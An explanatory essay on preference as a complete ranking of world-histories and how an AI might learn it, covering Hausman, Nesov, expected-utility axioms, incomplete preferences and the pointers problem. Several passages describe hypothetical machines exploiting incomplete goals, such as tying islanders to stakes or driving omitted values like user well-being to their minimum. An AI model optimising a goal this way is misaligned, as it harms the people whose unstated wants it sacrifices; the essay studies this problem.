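# Preference as a complete account of what a person wants, and how it could be learned

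## What preference means here

AI alignment is the study of how to make powerful AI systems do what people want. In one strand of its theory, a person's preference is a complete summary of what that person wants. It is an ordering of all the ways the world could go, which ranks any two of them as equal or one above the other. In ordinary speech, the word means something much narrower, such as a liking for tea or a single choice from a menu. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use it in still other senses, and much of the argument about whether a machine could learn what people want depends on which sense a writer has in mind.

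Nadia, a nurse, gave up smoking eleven months ago. At the end of a night shift, a colleague offers her a cigarette. She craves it strongly but knows she wouldn't much like it, because the last one tasted foul. She says, "Go on, I'd love one," mostly to be companionable, and takes it. On the whole, counting her health, her money, her daughter, the colleague's company and the relief of giving in, she would rather have stayed off cigarettes. Craving, liking, saying, choosing and wanting on the whole do not all agree here, and they can combine in other ways, as on another morning when her craving is just as strong but she refuses.

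From here on, "her preference" means the last item on that list. It ranks world-histories, each of which is one complete course of events, past and future, in full detail. Her preference is not the same as prudence or conscience. The pleasure of a cigarette counts for whatever it is worth to her, and someone else in her place might want, all things considered, to smoke.

### Hausman's total ranking

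The closest idea in philosophy comes from Daniel Hausman, who writes about the foundations of economics. In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* (2012), he identifies four main concepts behind the everyday word "preference". People may be comparing enjoyments, as Hausman does when he says his dog prefers ground beef to dry food. They may be judging one thing better than another in some respect, as when a politician prefers one policy to its rival but enjoys neither. They may mean favouring, as when an admissions rule gives one group a better chance. Or they may mean only a choice, as when a waiter asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad and just needs to know which to bring.

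Judgements of better and worse can be partial or total. A partial evaluation ranks options by one criterion, while a total evaluation ranks them by every consideration the person thinks relevant. In Hausman's example, Margaret Thatcher might have objected to state health care on ideological grounds but seen political reasons to bolster the National Health Service. To reach a total evaluation, she would have had to settle the conflict between these two partial ones. Hausman holds that preferences in economics mostly are, and should be, total comparative evaluations.

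Hausman's (2024) reason, given in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, is that economists explain a choice by the agent's beliefs, constraints and preferences. If Jill's preferences left out a moral commitment that affects what she does, these three together would no longer determine her choice, and the explanation would fail. Her preference ranking must therefore already include everything that affects her choice other than beliefs and constraints.

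The same reasoning expands what a person ranks. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much dinner he has eaten, whether he is on a diet, and whether the second scoop will drip on his good suit. No ranking of scoops holds across all these situations, but Jack could consistently rank complete states of the world that differ only in the number of scoops. Hausman acknowledges that this is an idealisation and that nobody has such a ranking in full. In the alignment usage, the things ranked are whole histories rather than states of the world at a moment.

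Erik Angner, in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), rejects the claims that economists use this concept of preference and that they should, and argues that economics needs no explicit definition of preference. He also reads Hausman as committed to an exhaustive weighing that real agents never carry out. Hausman answers that "total" means "not partial" and doesn't imply care. A total ranking may rest on a whim, overlook important facts, or change completely when the person thinks harder.

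That answer looks adequate for explaining what people buy, but it has an awkward consequence for Nadia. She knew what she was taking and what it would do to her. If everything that affects a choice, apart from belief and constraint, does so through preference, then her craving changed her ranking, and at seven that morning she preferred the cigarette. Hausman allows for a "blunder in execution", a slip between the ranking and the act, but giving in to a craving is not obviously a slip of that kind. A helper who wanted to help her well would need a concept of preference that allows her to knowingly choose something she does not prefer.

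### Nesov's correct answer

Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong (an online forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI), used "preference" in this sense between about 2009 and 2012. He argued that asking what a person prefers means asking for the correct answer, which may differ from the answer the person gives. He gave two reasons for distinguishing the two answers.

One is the size of the question. The things to compare are entire courses of events, or entire strategies for acting in them, and no human mind can hold even one. Whoever puts the comparison to a person in English has to simplify it drastically, and the yes or no that comes back is a reply to the simplified version. The other ground is error. People notice that they have answered wrongly, and when they do, they would rather not have the wrong answer count as right by definition. That a recording contains noise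 is no reason to define the music as music with noise. Nesov compared preference to what a computer program does, which its text fixes completely even where nobody could work it out in any finite time. (He had a formal definition as well, in terms of an ordering over lotteries on possible worlds.)

Hausman and Nesov agree that preference is comparative and total, but disagree about whether a person can get their own preference wrong. For Hausman, preference is a state of mind that combines with beliefs to produce choices. For Nesov, it is the standard by which a person's choices, statements and even sincere convictions about their own wishes can be mistaken. In Nesov's sense, Nadia may have made a mistake with the cigarette, but she may also be wrong in thinking that she would rather stay off cigarettes.

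Talk of a correct answer assumes that there is one, but whether a settled preference exists at all is disputed. Another participant in those exchanges objected that whims are all anyone can observe, and asked whether Nesov also believed in an ideal market price behind the daily noise of trading. Arthur Ripstein (2001), in *Preference*, raises a related difficulty. He argues that the preferences revealed by people's actual choices are too thin to serve as an account of practical reason, while idealised or considered preferences have enough structure only because they borrow independent standards. The second half of that argument applies to Nesov's account, because somebody has to decide what makes an answer correct, and the person's own answers cannot settle that alone. This doesn't show that the notion is empty, but it does mean that any account of "what she really wants" depends on judgements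 about which of her reactions to trust.

### What preference is not

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats desire as an evaluation of a single item and preference as an evaluation of one item relative to another. Nadia can desire the cigarette and also desire to stay off cigarettes without contradiction, but she cannot prefer each to the other, because if *A* ranks above *B* in an ordering, *B* does not rank above *A*. Preference also differs from betterness because it belongs to someone, so saying that Nadia prefers something leaves open whether it is better from any impersonal point of view.

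Stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, but people have many reasons for what they say besides reporting what they want. When Nadia said "I'd love one," for example, she was mostly being kind.

Revealed preference has a long history as a rival definition. In 1926 Frank Ramsey devised formal tools for turning an ordering of preferences into numbers that also show how strong the preferences are. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. As Schwarz explains in *Objects of revealed preference*, the idea behind such a programme is that an agent disposed to pick *X* when *Y* is available thereby counts as preferring *X*, and that a single scale of numbers can represent these dispositions if they are orderly enough. This report uses "revealed preference" in a slightly weaker sense, to mean the ordering that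 a person's choices would express if those choices were free of error.

Even error-free choices are not enough to reveal someone's preferences if we don't know their beliefs. Hausman gives an example from Francesco Guala in which Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, but Tony would rather be at Pizza Vesuvio, which he wrongly thinks is closed. An observer sees both men make the same choice, but only Vincent prefers the restaurant he chose. Choices also don't reveal preferences about outcomes that nobody gets to pick. A voter cares who wins the election and votes accordingly, but no single voter chooses the winner.

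AI researchers still use the behavioural sense of preference. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), a paper on training AI agents to be neutral about when they get shut down, explicitly treats preference as a matter of what the agent would reliably choose. That suits a project whose whole aim is to shape what an artificial agent does. Applied to the person a machine is meant to serve, the same definition would count every lapse as something the person wants.

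Welfare is how well someone's life goes for them, and people also want things that have nothing to do with their welfare. Hausman's example is Abigail, who prefers that the Republicans win back the Senate while rightly convinced that this will make no difference to her own interests, or even that the other result would serve them better. A machine that served Abigail's welfare would therefore sometimes act differently from one that served her preferences. Some philosophers define well-being in terms of preferences, though few of them count the satisfaction of every preference, and Hausman criticises such definitions in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*.

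### Why designers of powerful AI wanted it

The idea of preference as an ordering of everything took on its present role in the Friendly AI discussions, an early debate, much of it on LessWrong, about how to build a machine more capable than any human whose goals would still be good for humans. People there were drawn to a complete ordering because a goal doesn't protect anything its author leaves out. One contributor to the forum imagined telling a machine to keep the people of an island from drowning as the sea rises. It could tie them all to giant stakes, above the water and unable to move. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 400 islanders and the machine scores each plan by how many it expects to survive. Evacuation carries a small risk and scores 399.99, while the stakes score 400. The scoring rule doesn't include freedom of movement, so the machine gives up all of it for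 a hundredth of a life. A more capable machine can find more trades like this.

Adding freedom to the rule fixes one omission, but the rule still leaves out many other things people care about. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, reviewed thought experiments from moral philosophy and findings from psychology and neuroeconomics, and concluded that human values are complex and difficult to specify. They recommended theories of *ideal* preference as a promising basis for machine ethics. Nesov went further, concluding that the machine needs the whole of human preference and that nobody has to understand it first. Software can translate a program from one machine language into another without anyone knowing what the program is for, and he hoped that some procedure could similarly transfer preference from people to a machine.

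A good objection to this was that someone could have wants as intricate as anyone's and still give up all the rest to fill the universe with a single pleasure. A machine with that one goal would serve this person perfectly well, and human beings might be like that. Nesov replied by asking how anyone could find out that a simplified goal was good enough without already having a better judge of such matters than a human. This doesn't rule out the possibility, but it shifts the burden of proof to the designer who settles for a short list of goals, since that designer is betting that nothing important is missing from it.

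### Numbers, models and the chain from wants to help

To calculate with an ordering, a designer turns it into a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If only the order matters, scores of 3, 2 and 1 for three histories carry the same information as 100, 7 and 0. The numbers record a ranking; they don't measure pleasure, and nobody pursues them. A representation theorem specifies the conditions an ordering must meet for such a function to exist.

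A person could have a utility function without being able to write it down. In the LessWrong thread *Post Your Utility Function*, one reader observed that remarkably few people had posted theirs. Another pointed out that they could not write down their own wave function (the physicist's full description of a system) either, and that this was no evidence of lacking one. A third thought the idea fit humans badly because their positive and negative feelings work partly independently, and no single number can capture both.

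A reward function gives numbers to single states or steps, and their sum over time plays the part of utility. For a history *h* that passes through states *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on:

*U*(*h*) = *r*(*s*₁) + *r*(*s*₂) + *r*(*s*₃) + …

A short rule about days is attractive because it can score any number of possible years. But a sum of daily scores doesn't depend on the order of the days unless the states include a record of the past. If Nadia gets one point for each smoke-free day, a year that begins with a month of smoking scores the same as a year that ends with one, even though she would not rank them equal.

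The remaining term is the human model, the assumption that links what a person wants to what they do, including how they make mistakes. Suppose Nadia takes the cigarette. If the model is that people always take what they prefer, this shows that she prefers to smoke. If the model is that tired people with a craving take whatever is within reach, it shows almost nothing about her preference. The observation is the same in both cases, so the conclusion comes largely from the model.

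The human model is therefore one part of a longer process. A preference affects the world only through an imperfect mind, with its cravings, false beliefs and short attention. The mind produces behaviour, including speech, but most of it leaves no evidence that an observer can collect. The observer uses the available evidence and a human model to infer something about the preference, then acts on that inference. LessWrong's *Preference*, a wiki entry last edited in 2012, divides the technical task into acquiring preferences from a user, modelling them mathematically, representing them in a formal language and reasoning with the result. That list starts partway through the process, when somebody questions the user, and leaves out how the user's mind has already affected the answers.

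Luke Muehlhauser's *A brief tutorial on preferences in AI* begins with an interest in methods for learning a person's utility function from human behaviour, which is inconsistent. One commenter wondered why anyone would study behaviour when a capable enough machine could simulate a smarter version of the person and ask her. But the simulation would have to start from something known about the person, and its makers would have to say which changes make her smarter and which turn her into somebody else. Nadia's colleague has only seen her take a cigarette and heard her say that she would love one, and on that evidence he may well buy her a packet for her birthday.

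## How one ordering can hold everything a person wants

When Nadia's colleague gives her a birthday present, he can only change how likely different world-histories are, and the same is true of a machine that tries to help her. To choose well, a helper needs to know both how she ranks those histories from best to worst and how large a risk of a bad outcome she would accept for the chance of a good one.

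In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the standard way to put this into numbers. They considered gambles, also called lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An outcome that is certain is a gamble with only one entry. According to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, their great insight was to deduce a person's preferences over outcomes from her preferences over gambles.

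### Four axioms and what follows from them

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes four things about a person's preferences. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, lists them in a plain form. Writing *A* ≽ *B* for "she finds *A* at least as good as *B*", they are:

- *Completeness*: for any gambles *A* and *B*, either *A* ≽ *B* or *B* ≽ *A*. If both hold, the two are tied.
- *Transitivity*: if *A* ≽ *B* and *B* ≽ *C*, then *A* ≽ *C*.
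- *Continuity*: if *A* ≽ *B* ≽ *C*, there is some probability *p* such that a gamble giving *A* with probability *p*, and *C* otherwise, is exactly as good as *B*.
- *Independence*: *A* ≽ *B* exactly when a chance *p* of *A*, with *C* otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of *B*, with *C* otherwise. This holds for any *C* and any *p* above zero.

Anyone whose preferences meet all four conditions has a utility function *u* over outcomes such that, of any two gambles, she prefers the one with the higher expected utility:

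*EU* = *p*₁*u*(*o*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*o*₂) + …

Here *p*₁ is the probability of outcome *o*₁, and so on. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point. Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every score, doesn't change her preferences among gambles, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how hot it is.

Suppose Nadia's best outcome is never smoking again, her worst is going back to twenty a day, and one cigarette a month with her colleague falls in between. Because the scale and zero point are arbitrary, the best can score 1 and the worst 0. If she finds the monthly cigarette exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, it scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. A doctor then offers her a treatment with a 60% chance of ending her smoking for good and a 40% chance of returning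 her to twenty a day. The treatment scores 0.6, so the theory predicts that she will turn it down and keep the monthly cigarette. She doesn't have to calculate these scores to choose this way, because she prefers a 70% chance of the best outcome to a 60% chance and has already judged the monthly cigarette equal to the 70% chance.

A ranking of the three outcomes would not be enough to make that prediction. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 give the same ranking as 100, 7 and 0, but they can lead to different choices between the middle outcome and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst. With the first set, the gamble's expected score is 1.6, below the middle outcome's 2. With the second, it is 30, above the middle outcome's 7.

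Each axiom is disputed. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a stamp collector. She prefers stamp *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. Starting with *A*, she pays to exchange it for *C*, pays again to exchange *C* for *B*, and pays a third time to get *A* back. She is now 30 cents poorer with the same stamp, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. The argument assumes that she will keep paying regardless of how the earlier trades went.

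A well-known counterexample to transitivity involves 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the rest with one grain more than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may call each pair equal, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Someone who shares Nesov's view of preference can answer that each grain makes the coffee very slightly worse for her, and that she is mistaken when she calls two neighbouring cups equal.

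Continuity rules out wants that have absolute priority over others. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give it up only so that a machine will put an instruction to shut down above any amount of success at its task. They compare options by the instruction first and use the task only to break ties. They also recognize that this is hard to extend to other rules. Driving always carries some chance of killing a person, so a machine that put "do not kill" absolutely above errands could never drive out to fetch a coffee. People who love their children still drive them to school, which suggests that continuity describes most human wants fairly well.

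### Why the ordering covers whole histories

A hospital in the city offers Nadia a job, and her partner may or may not come with her. With invented scores, her four possible futures are:

| | With her partner | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to the city | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Stays | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Moving to the city adds 0.4 to her score if her partner is with her and subtracts 0.2 if she is alone. No fixed value for "city" fits both cases, and changing the scale can't help because her preference between home and the city reverses. The value of her partner's company also depends on where she lives, adding 0.2 at home and 0.8 in the city. A helper who knows all four scores can still advise her. If *q* is the chance that her partner comes wherever she lives, moving scores 0.2 + 0.8*q* and staying scores 0.4 + 0.2*q*, so moving is better whenever *q* is above one third.

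Adding up separate scores works only if the ranking on one feature stays the same whatever the others are. Benavoli and colleagues rely on this condition, called mutual preferential independence, when they score the shutdown instruction separately from the task. Some wants are separate in this way (Nadia's taste in tea probably doesn't depend on where she works), but a designer can't assume this independence.

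The past also matters, as it did with the order of Nadia's smoke-free days. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, the desire to keep a promise. Whenever the value a person places on one thing depends on another, the description of what she is ranking has to include both. Only a complete world-history is guaranteed to include everything she might care about.

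An ordering of such items is enormous. Twenty features that are each either present or absent, such as living in the city, having a partner and smoking, combine into 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 outcomes, which form about 550 billion pairs. At one comparison a second, comparing every pair would take more than 17,000 years. Transitivity makes most of these comparisons unnecessary, because someone who puts *A* above *B* and *B* above *C* doesn't need to compare *A* with *C*. Even so, an efficient sorting method needs at least 19.5 million comparisons, which would take more than seven months nonstop at the same rate. Each additional feature doubles the number of outcomes.

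If no feature affected the value of any other, 20 numbers would be enough. If features interacted only in pairs, as the city and the partner do, the designer would need another 190, one for each pair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a bare list of comparisons between whole courses of events would take up far too much space and give little or no guidance in a new situation. They argue that utility functions are useful in practice largely because people design them to be compact. But any compact description assumes that certain features and interactions are safe to ignore, and that assumption could be wrong.

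### What happens to the features a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a robot's goal leaves out some of what a person wants. In the paper's model, a human cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. She can change the world only through a robot, and she gives it a goal that includes only *J* of the attributes, with *J* smaller than *L*. The world can hold only so much of everything at once, so beyond some point, more of one attribute means less of another. The robot keeps changing the world to raise its score on the goal as high as possible, and that goal is its only connection to what she wants.

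Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designer's goal includes only revenue and engagement quality. In their simulation, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. The same happened, sooner or later, with every other pair of attributes they put in the goal.

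For example, suppose the system starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement quality and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a true utility of 18. When it reaches 5 units of each attribute, the goal's score has risen from 6 to 10 and true utility from 18 to 20. But the goal's score can rise further, to a maximum of about 14.1, with about 7.07 units each of revenue and engagement quality and no diversity or well-being. True utility is then also about 14.1, below the 18 it started at.

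The paper's first theorem generalises the end of this story. If the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute missing from the goal is at its minimum there. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use what this frees up to raise an attribute in the goal, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

That alone needn't be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. But the second theorem shows that, for any level of utility, however low, optimising any incomplete goal will eventually bring the human down to that level or below it if two conditions hold. Some missing attribute must be able to fall far enough, and the possible states at least as good as any given level must form a compact set. Roughly, compactness here means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or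 bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse: where the compactness condition fails, there is some incomplete goal that the robot can pursue to the limit without utility staying below a certain level. Diminishing returns can make the condition hold. If each further unit of an attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it uses, and the human's total utility is a sum of separate terms, trade-offs that began as improvements eventually become losses.

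The model shows that omitting something valuable can be worse than just failing to promote it, because the robot gains by using it up. But the loss is limited where the missing attributes cannot fall very far, and a robot that stops early may leave everyone better off, as it would in the example by stopping at 20. The model also assumes that more of each attribute is always better, which is not true of Nadia and the city.

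Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. A robot that held constant every attribute missing from its goal could only do good, but it would have to know what those attributes were or avoid changing almost anything. The human could instead revise the goal as the world changes. If the robot may waste resources without limit, this achieves nothing, and her safest course is to switch it off at once. If it lowers a missing attribute only to raise one in the goal, she can do better by always listing the *J* attributes she currently cares about most, measured by how much utility a unit of resources spent on each would add. They prove that small enough steps then bring steady improvement until her top *J* + 1 attributes matter equally. This method requires her to know what matters most to her at each point, but not to write down everything she wants.

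*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the worry from omissions to errors of any kind. They note that most known cases of machines exploiting a flawed goal have been harmless, and that it is unclear how easily designers could avoid the harmful scenarios in earlier work. In their model, the machine maximises an approximation to the designer's true scores for outcomes. They measure how many bits of information about the true scores the approximation contains, where the answer to a yes-or-no question supplies at most one bit. Under their conditions, a capable enough machine with a fixed goal about outcomes produces a catastrophe unless the approximation contains an impractically large number of these bits.

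In this model, an incompetent machine is safe. A robot running an untrained network falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot maximising a random score would rearrange the world. The result therefore depends on the assumption that nearly all the outcomes a powerful machine might aim for are close to worthless compared with the current state of the world. Limiting the machine's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something of value.

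### Options that resist ranking

Both of these models give the human a utility function, which assumes she can rank any two outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted that people always can. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a parallel theory without this assumption, known as completeness. He thought it was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, because it describes people inaccurately and is hard to accept even as an ideal. In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated but held if a finite number of linear functions defined the ordering.

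The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the gaps in people's preferences by how they could be resolved. Some have exactly one resolution, because the person already has a complete ranking and only has to discover it by reflection or observation. Others could be resolved in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. Still others may be impossible to resolve, as when someone is asked whether she would rather see the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. In speaking of a correct answer, Nesov treats every gap as having exactly one resolution, which is a large assumption to make about people.

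Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option and still not regard them as equal. If she did regard them as equal, an extra £100 for staying would make her prefer to stay. If she still can't say which is better with the £100 added, her ranking has a gap there. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who has written about incommensurable values, which no common unit measures. They argue that in such cases a person's reasons may not be enough to establish that one option is better. They also cite experiments that found gaps of this kind in people's actual preferences.

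Some philosophers reply that such gaps are irrational. Johan Gustafsson has argued that they, too, expose a person to a money pump. Suppose the woman begins with staying plus £100. She swaps it for emigrating, and then swaps emigrating for staying without the £100, because in each swap she ranks neither option above the other. She has lost £100. Elliott Thornley answers that she can refuse any offer she likes less than something she has already turned down, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree. She turned down staying with £100, so she won't accept staying without it. This rule makes her choices depend on her past offers, but it prevents the loss.

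According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many decision theorists accept gaps on other grounds, holding that rationality constrains only the judgements a person actually makes and doesn't require her to have one about every pair of options. Most still ask that her preferences be coherently extendible, meaning she could fill the gaps without breaking transitivity or any other rational requirement.

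An ordering with gaps can be represented precisely by a set of utility functions rather than one. The person prefers one option to another when every function in the set gives it a higher score. Suppose one function gives most weight to freedom and another to security. Staying scores 0.80 on the first and 0.30 on the second, and emigrating scores 0.30 and 0.80, so the person prefers neither. An extra £100 raises staying to 0.81 and 0.31, which makes it better than staying without the money but still not better than emigrating. A third country with little freedom and little security scores 0.20 on both, so the person prefers every other option to it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that any ordering of gambles that meets the standard axioms other than completeness has such a set, and that the set is unique in a well-defined sense.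 Their proof requires the possible prizes to form a compact metric space, as any finite list of prizes does.

Benavoli and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn such a set from choices. They simulated a chooser with two hidden utility functions who could keep both options when neither scored better on both functions. After 100 choices, their statistical method recovered both functions, up to changes of scale that leave the choices the same. The test was favourable because the data were simulated, the options varied along a single line, and the method assumed that there were two functions.

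They then worked out what happens if the chooser has to pick one option every time. They assume that she resolves each conflict by weighting her two functions, and that the weights vary a little from one occasion to the next, so she may pick staying on Monday and emigrating on Tuesday. To an observer who assumes a single utility function, she seems to make random errors, which look largest where her values conflict most, even though she has made none. People who compare the outputs of language models for training usually have to choose one of the two, and Benavoli and colleagues therefore consider the procedure flawed from the start. Their proof depends on one account of how people settle such conflicts, though they note that others have found the same effect with different accounts.

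### Whether an ordering keeps the content of values

A set of utility functions answers the objection that a single scale cannot hold every value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise another objection, which applies to sets as well. They call preference a "thin" concept because it records only that one option is better than another. People usually choose for reasons that involve thicker concepts, such as health, beauty or honesty, which both describe and evaluate a thing. An ordering contains only the results of these judgements. Without the judgements themselves, they argue, nobody is likely to predict how a person's preferences extend to new options in ways she would endorse.

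They think that scoring the thick concepts as features doesn't fully solve the problem. To judge whether an act was helpful, for example, an observer has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act made it easier. They propose to model a decision in stages. A person first evaluates the options under several concepts, then weighs the results against each other where she can, leaving gaps where she cannot, and only then chooses. In this model, she builds a preference from her values, so it cannot be the most basic fact about what she wants.

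A defender of the complete ordering can accept much of this. Suppose Nadia stays off cigarettes for her health, and her neighbour Omar stays off them to save money. If asked to rank smoking, vaping and doing neither, they give the same answer. Then a harmless but expensive cigarette comes onto the market. Nadia might well take it up, but Omar won't. If each of them has an ordering of all possible histories, the two orderings already differ over histories that include the new cigarette, and they leave out nothing that affects what either person wants. But no helper has the whole ordering, and a short list of comparisons could easily make the two look alike. To tell them apart before the new cigarette appeared, a helper would have had to ask them why they didn't smoke.

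## Why people cannot read off their own preferences

Asking Nadia and Omar why they don't smoke helps only if they know the answer. They probably do, since people can often explain small choices like this one fairly well. Stating a whole preference is much harder. Lapses of memory and attention cause some of the difficulty, but some would remain even for a perfectly honest person who never made a mistake in reasoning.

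### An answer can be settled without being known

Nesov published a formal counterpart to his comparison of preference to what a computer program does in 2010. It concerns an idealised agent, a computer program that decides what to do by proving theorems about itself and the world.

Nesov starts with a formal system for proving things, such as arithmetic or set theory, and adds two symbols. *A* stands for the action the agent will actually take, and *U* for the resulting utility. Each symbol has its own axioms, which are statements the system takes as given. The axioms for *A* describe the agent's program, and those for *U* describe what the agent is trying to achieve. In general, neither set mentions the other symbol.

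Suppose the axioms imply that *A* = 1 and *U* = 10. We can learn almost nothing about what the agent wants from the number 10 alone, because all the relevant structure is in the axioms that define *U*. Nesov therefore calls the definition of *U* the agent's preference.

The agent decides by looking for proofs of statements such as "if *A* = 1, then *U* = 10". When its time runs out, it takes the action for which it has proved the highest utility. A utility function is a rule *F* that sums up all these statements. The agent must be able to prove that *F*(*A*) = *U* and to prove a definite value of *F* for each available action. Only one rule can meet both conditions, because if two rules gave different values for the same action, the agent could prove that the action leads to two different utilities.

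The agent has to derive its utility function *F*. For example, suppose its preference is that *U* is 10 if a certain program *P* outputs 1, and 3 if *P* outputs 2. The text of *P* looks nothing like the agent's own program, but the two always produce the same output. The axioms for *U* don't mention the agent, so at first it can't tell how *U* depends on its action. Once it proves that the two programs always agree, it can conclude that *F*(1) = 10 and *F*(2) = 3, and it takes action 1. Its preference was complete from the start, but it had no utility function until it found the proof.

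The agent can't avoid this work by first finding out what it will do. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows it. So if the agent could prove early on that *A* = 2, it could also prove that "if *A* = 1, then *U* = 100,000". It would then take action 1 to get the 100,000, contradicting its proof that *A* = 2. A consistent agent must therefore reason from the definitions of its action and utility without knowing their values.

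Even a flawless reasoner has to act before it has proved everything that follows from its axioms, so it can have an exact preference and still not know what it prefers. Nadia is worse off than this agent, because she can't see any axioms either, and nobody has shown that anything in her brain functions as axioms. Nesov's definition shows that the idea of an exact preference its owner can't state is coherent, but it doesn't show that people have one.

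Nesov himself came to doubt part of this picture. He had long assumed that a machine could extract some "preference" from people and then optimise it. He now thought that the rest of a person's mind can always question any explicit statement of what she cares about, so she can only guess and look for better ways of guessing. Someone objected that a human mind is a finite computer, so if it had a complete description of itself, it would know what it cares about, except for whatever it had not yet worked out. Nesov answered that in this unhelpful sense, everyone also knows what they should do, except for their moral uncertainty.

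If people can't state their preference, they also can't check a machine's version of it by reading it. Another participant asked how anyone would know that a machine had the right preferences and not ones corrupted by a subtle bug. Nesov replied that he didn't expect an explicit result to inspect. People would instead have to understand the procedure itself, probably by studying it on simple examples.

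### Questions leave most of the world out

As Nesov pointed out, a question in English drastically simplifies the histories it describes, so the person answering has to fill in what is missing.

Suppose someone asks Nadia whether she would rather take the hospital job in the city. Under the invented scores for her four possible futures, moving is worth 0.2 + 0.8*q* and staying is worth 0.4 + 0.2*q*, where *q* is the chance that her partner comes with her. At breakfast she thinks the chance is 50%, so moving scores 0.6 and staying 0.5, and she says yes. After an argument that evening, she thinks the chance is 20%, so moving scores 0.36 and staying 0.44, and she says no. Her ranking of the four futures hasn't changed. Her answer changed because the question didn't specify whether her partner would come, so she relied on her own estimate at the time.

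A better question would mention her partner, but then it would also have to mention her daughter's school, the rent and her night shifts. (People's answers can also change with the wording alone, which raises the separate problem of whether they have a settled preference at all.)

One critic doubted that replacing questions with simulated games would help, because people would contradict themselves in the games too, or "just melt down". Nesov replied that the strategies he wanted to compare were mathematical objects, and that he had never meant for anyone to play the games. In his view, the most important questions are ones that nobody could physically ask or answer.

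### People want things that may exist only in their own picture of the world

A machine could show people pictures instead of asking questions. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him snapshots of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one of these worlds, a genocide is quietly taking place in a country that gets little attention. He would much prefer the same world without the genocide, but the snapshots don't show it, so he ranks the two worlds about the same. He gives low ranks only to worlds where mass graves have reached the news. The AI may then learn that he wants genocides to go unreported.

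The obvious remedy is for the AI to serve what Wentworth cares about and not his impression of it. But he cares about things like trees, other people and their happiness, which he can't access directly. His mind infers them from light and sound, and a face that seems to smile may be grimacing in pain. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. Wentworth wants the real people behind these inferences to be happy, including people he will never meet. Someone else might likewise want ghosts to be happy, and not just want to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for this person.

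Wentworth replaces the person with an ideal reasoner to show that the problem doesn't come from human irrationality. The reasoner has a model of how everything in the world affects everything else, and it chooses the action with the highest expected utility under that model. The model can be enormous because the reasoner works out each part only when a decision requires it. The reasoner can therefore care about people it has never thought about.

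Even this reasoner knows only its own estimate of how well things are going. It may want someone who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, and never find out whether they are. Its behaviour reveals even less, because it acts only on that estimate, and its actions can't show how much it cares about people whose lives they don't affect.

Wentworth also considers having the AI describe its possible actions and asking the person to rank them. To rank them well, she would need to foresee the consequences of each action, which requires an accurate picture of the world and a great deal of thinking. She would also need the concepts to understand the action itself. A premodern thinker, for example, lacked the concepts to judge a plan for genetic engineering.

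An AI that adopts a person's picture of the world may predict events badly, but a more accurate picture may leave out some of what she cares about. To help her, the AI needs to know what, if anything, each of her concepts corresponds to in reality. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. The concept of a ghost probably has no real counterpart, but the concept of a tree probably has a clear one, because examining one tree tells an observer something about others, and even an alien could notice that pattern.

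Many concepts fall in between. Suppose Nadia wants her lungs to be "clean" again. A lung specialist would talk about inflammation, scarring and the risk of cancer, none of which is the same as being dirty. Only some of the damage heals. Nadia has never had to decide which of these she most wants to improve, so she can't tell the specialist what "clean" should mean.

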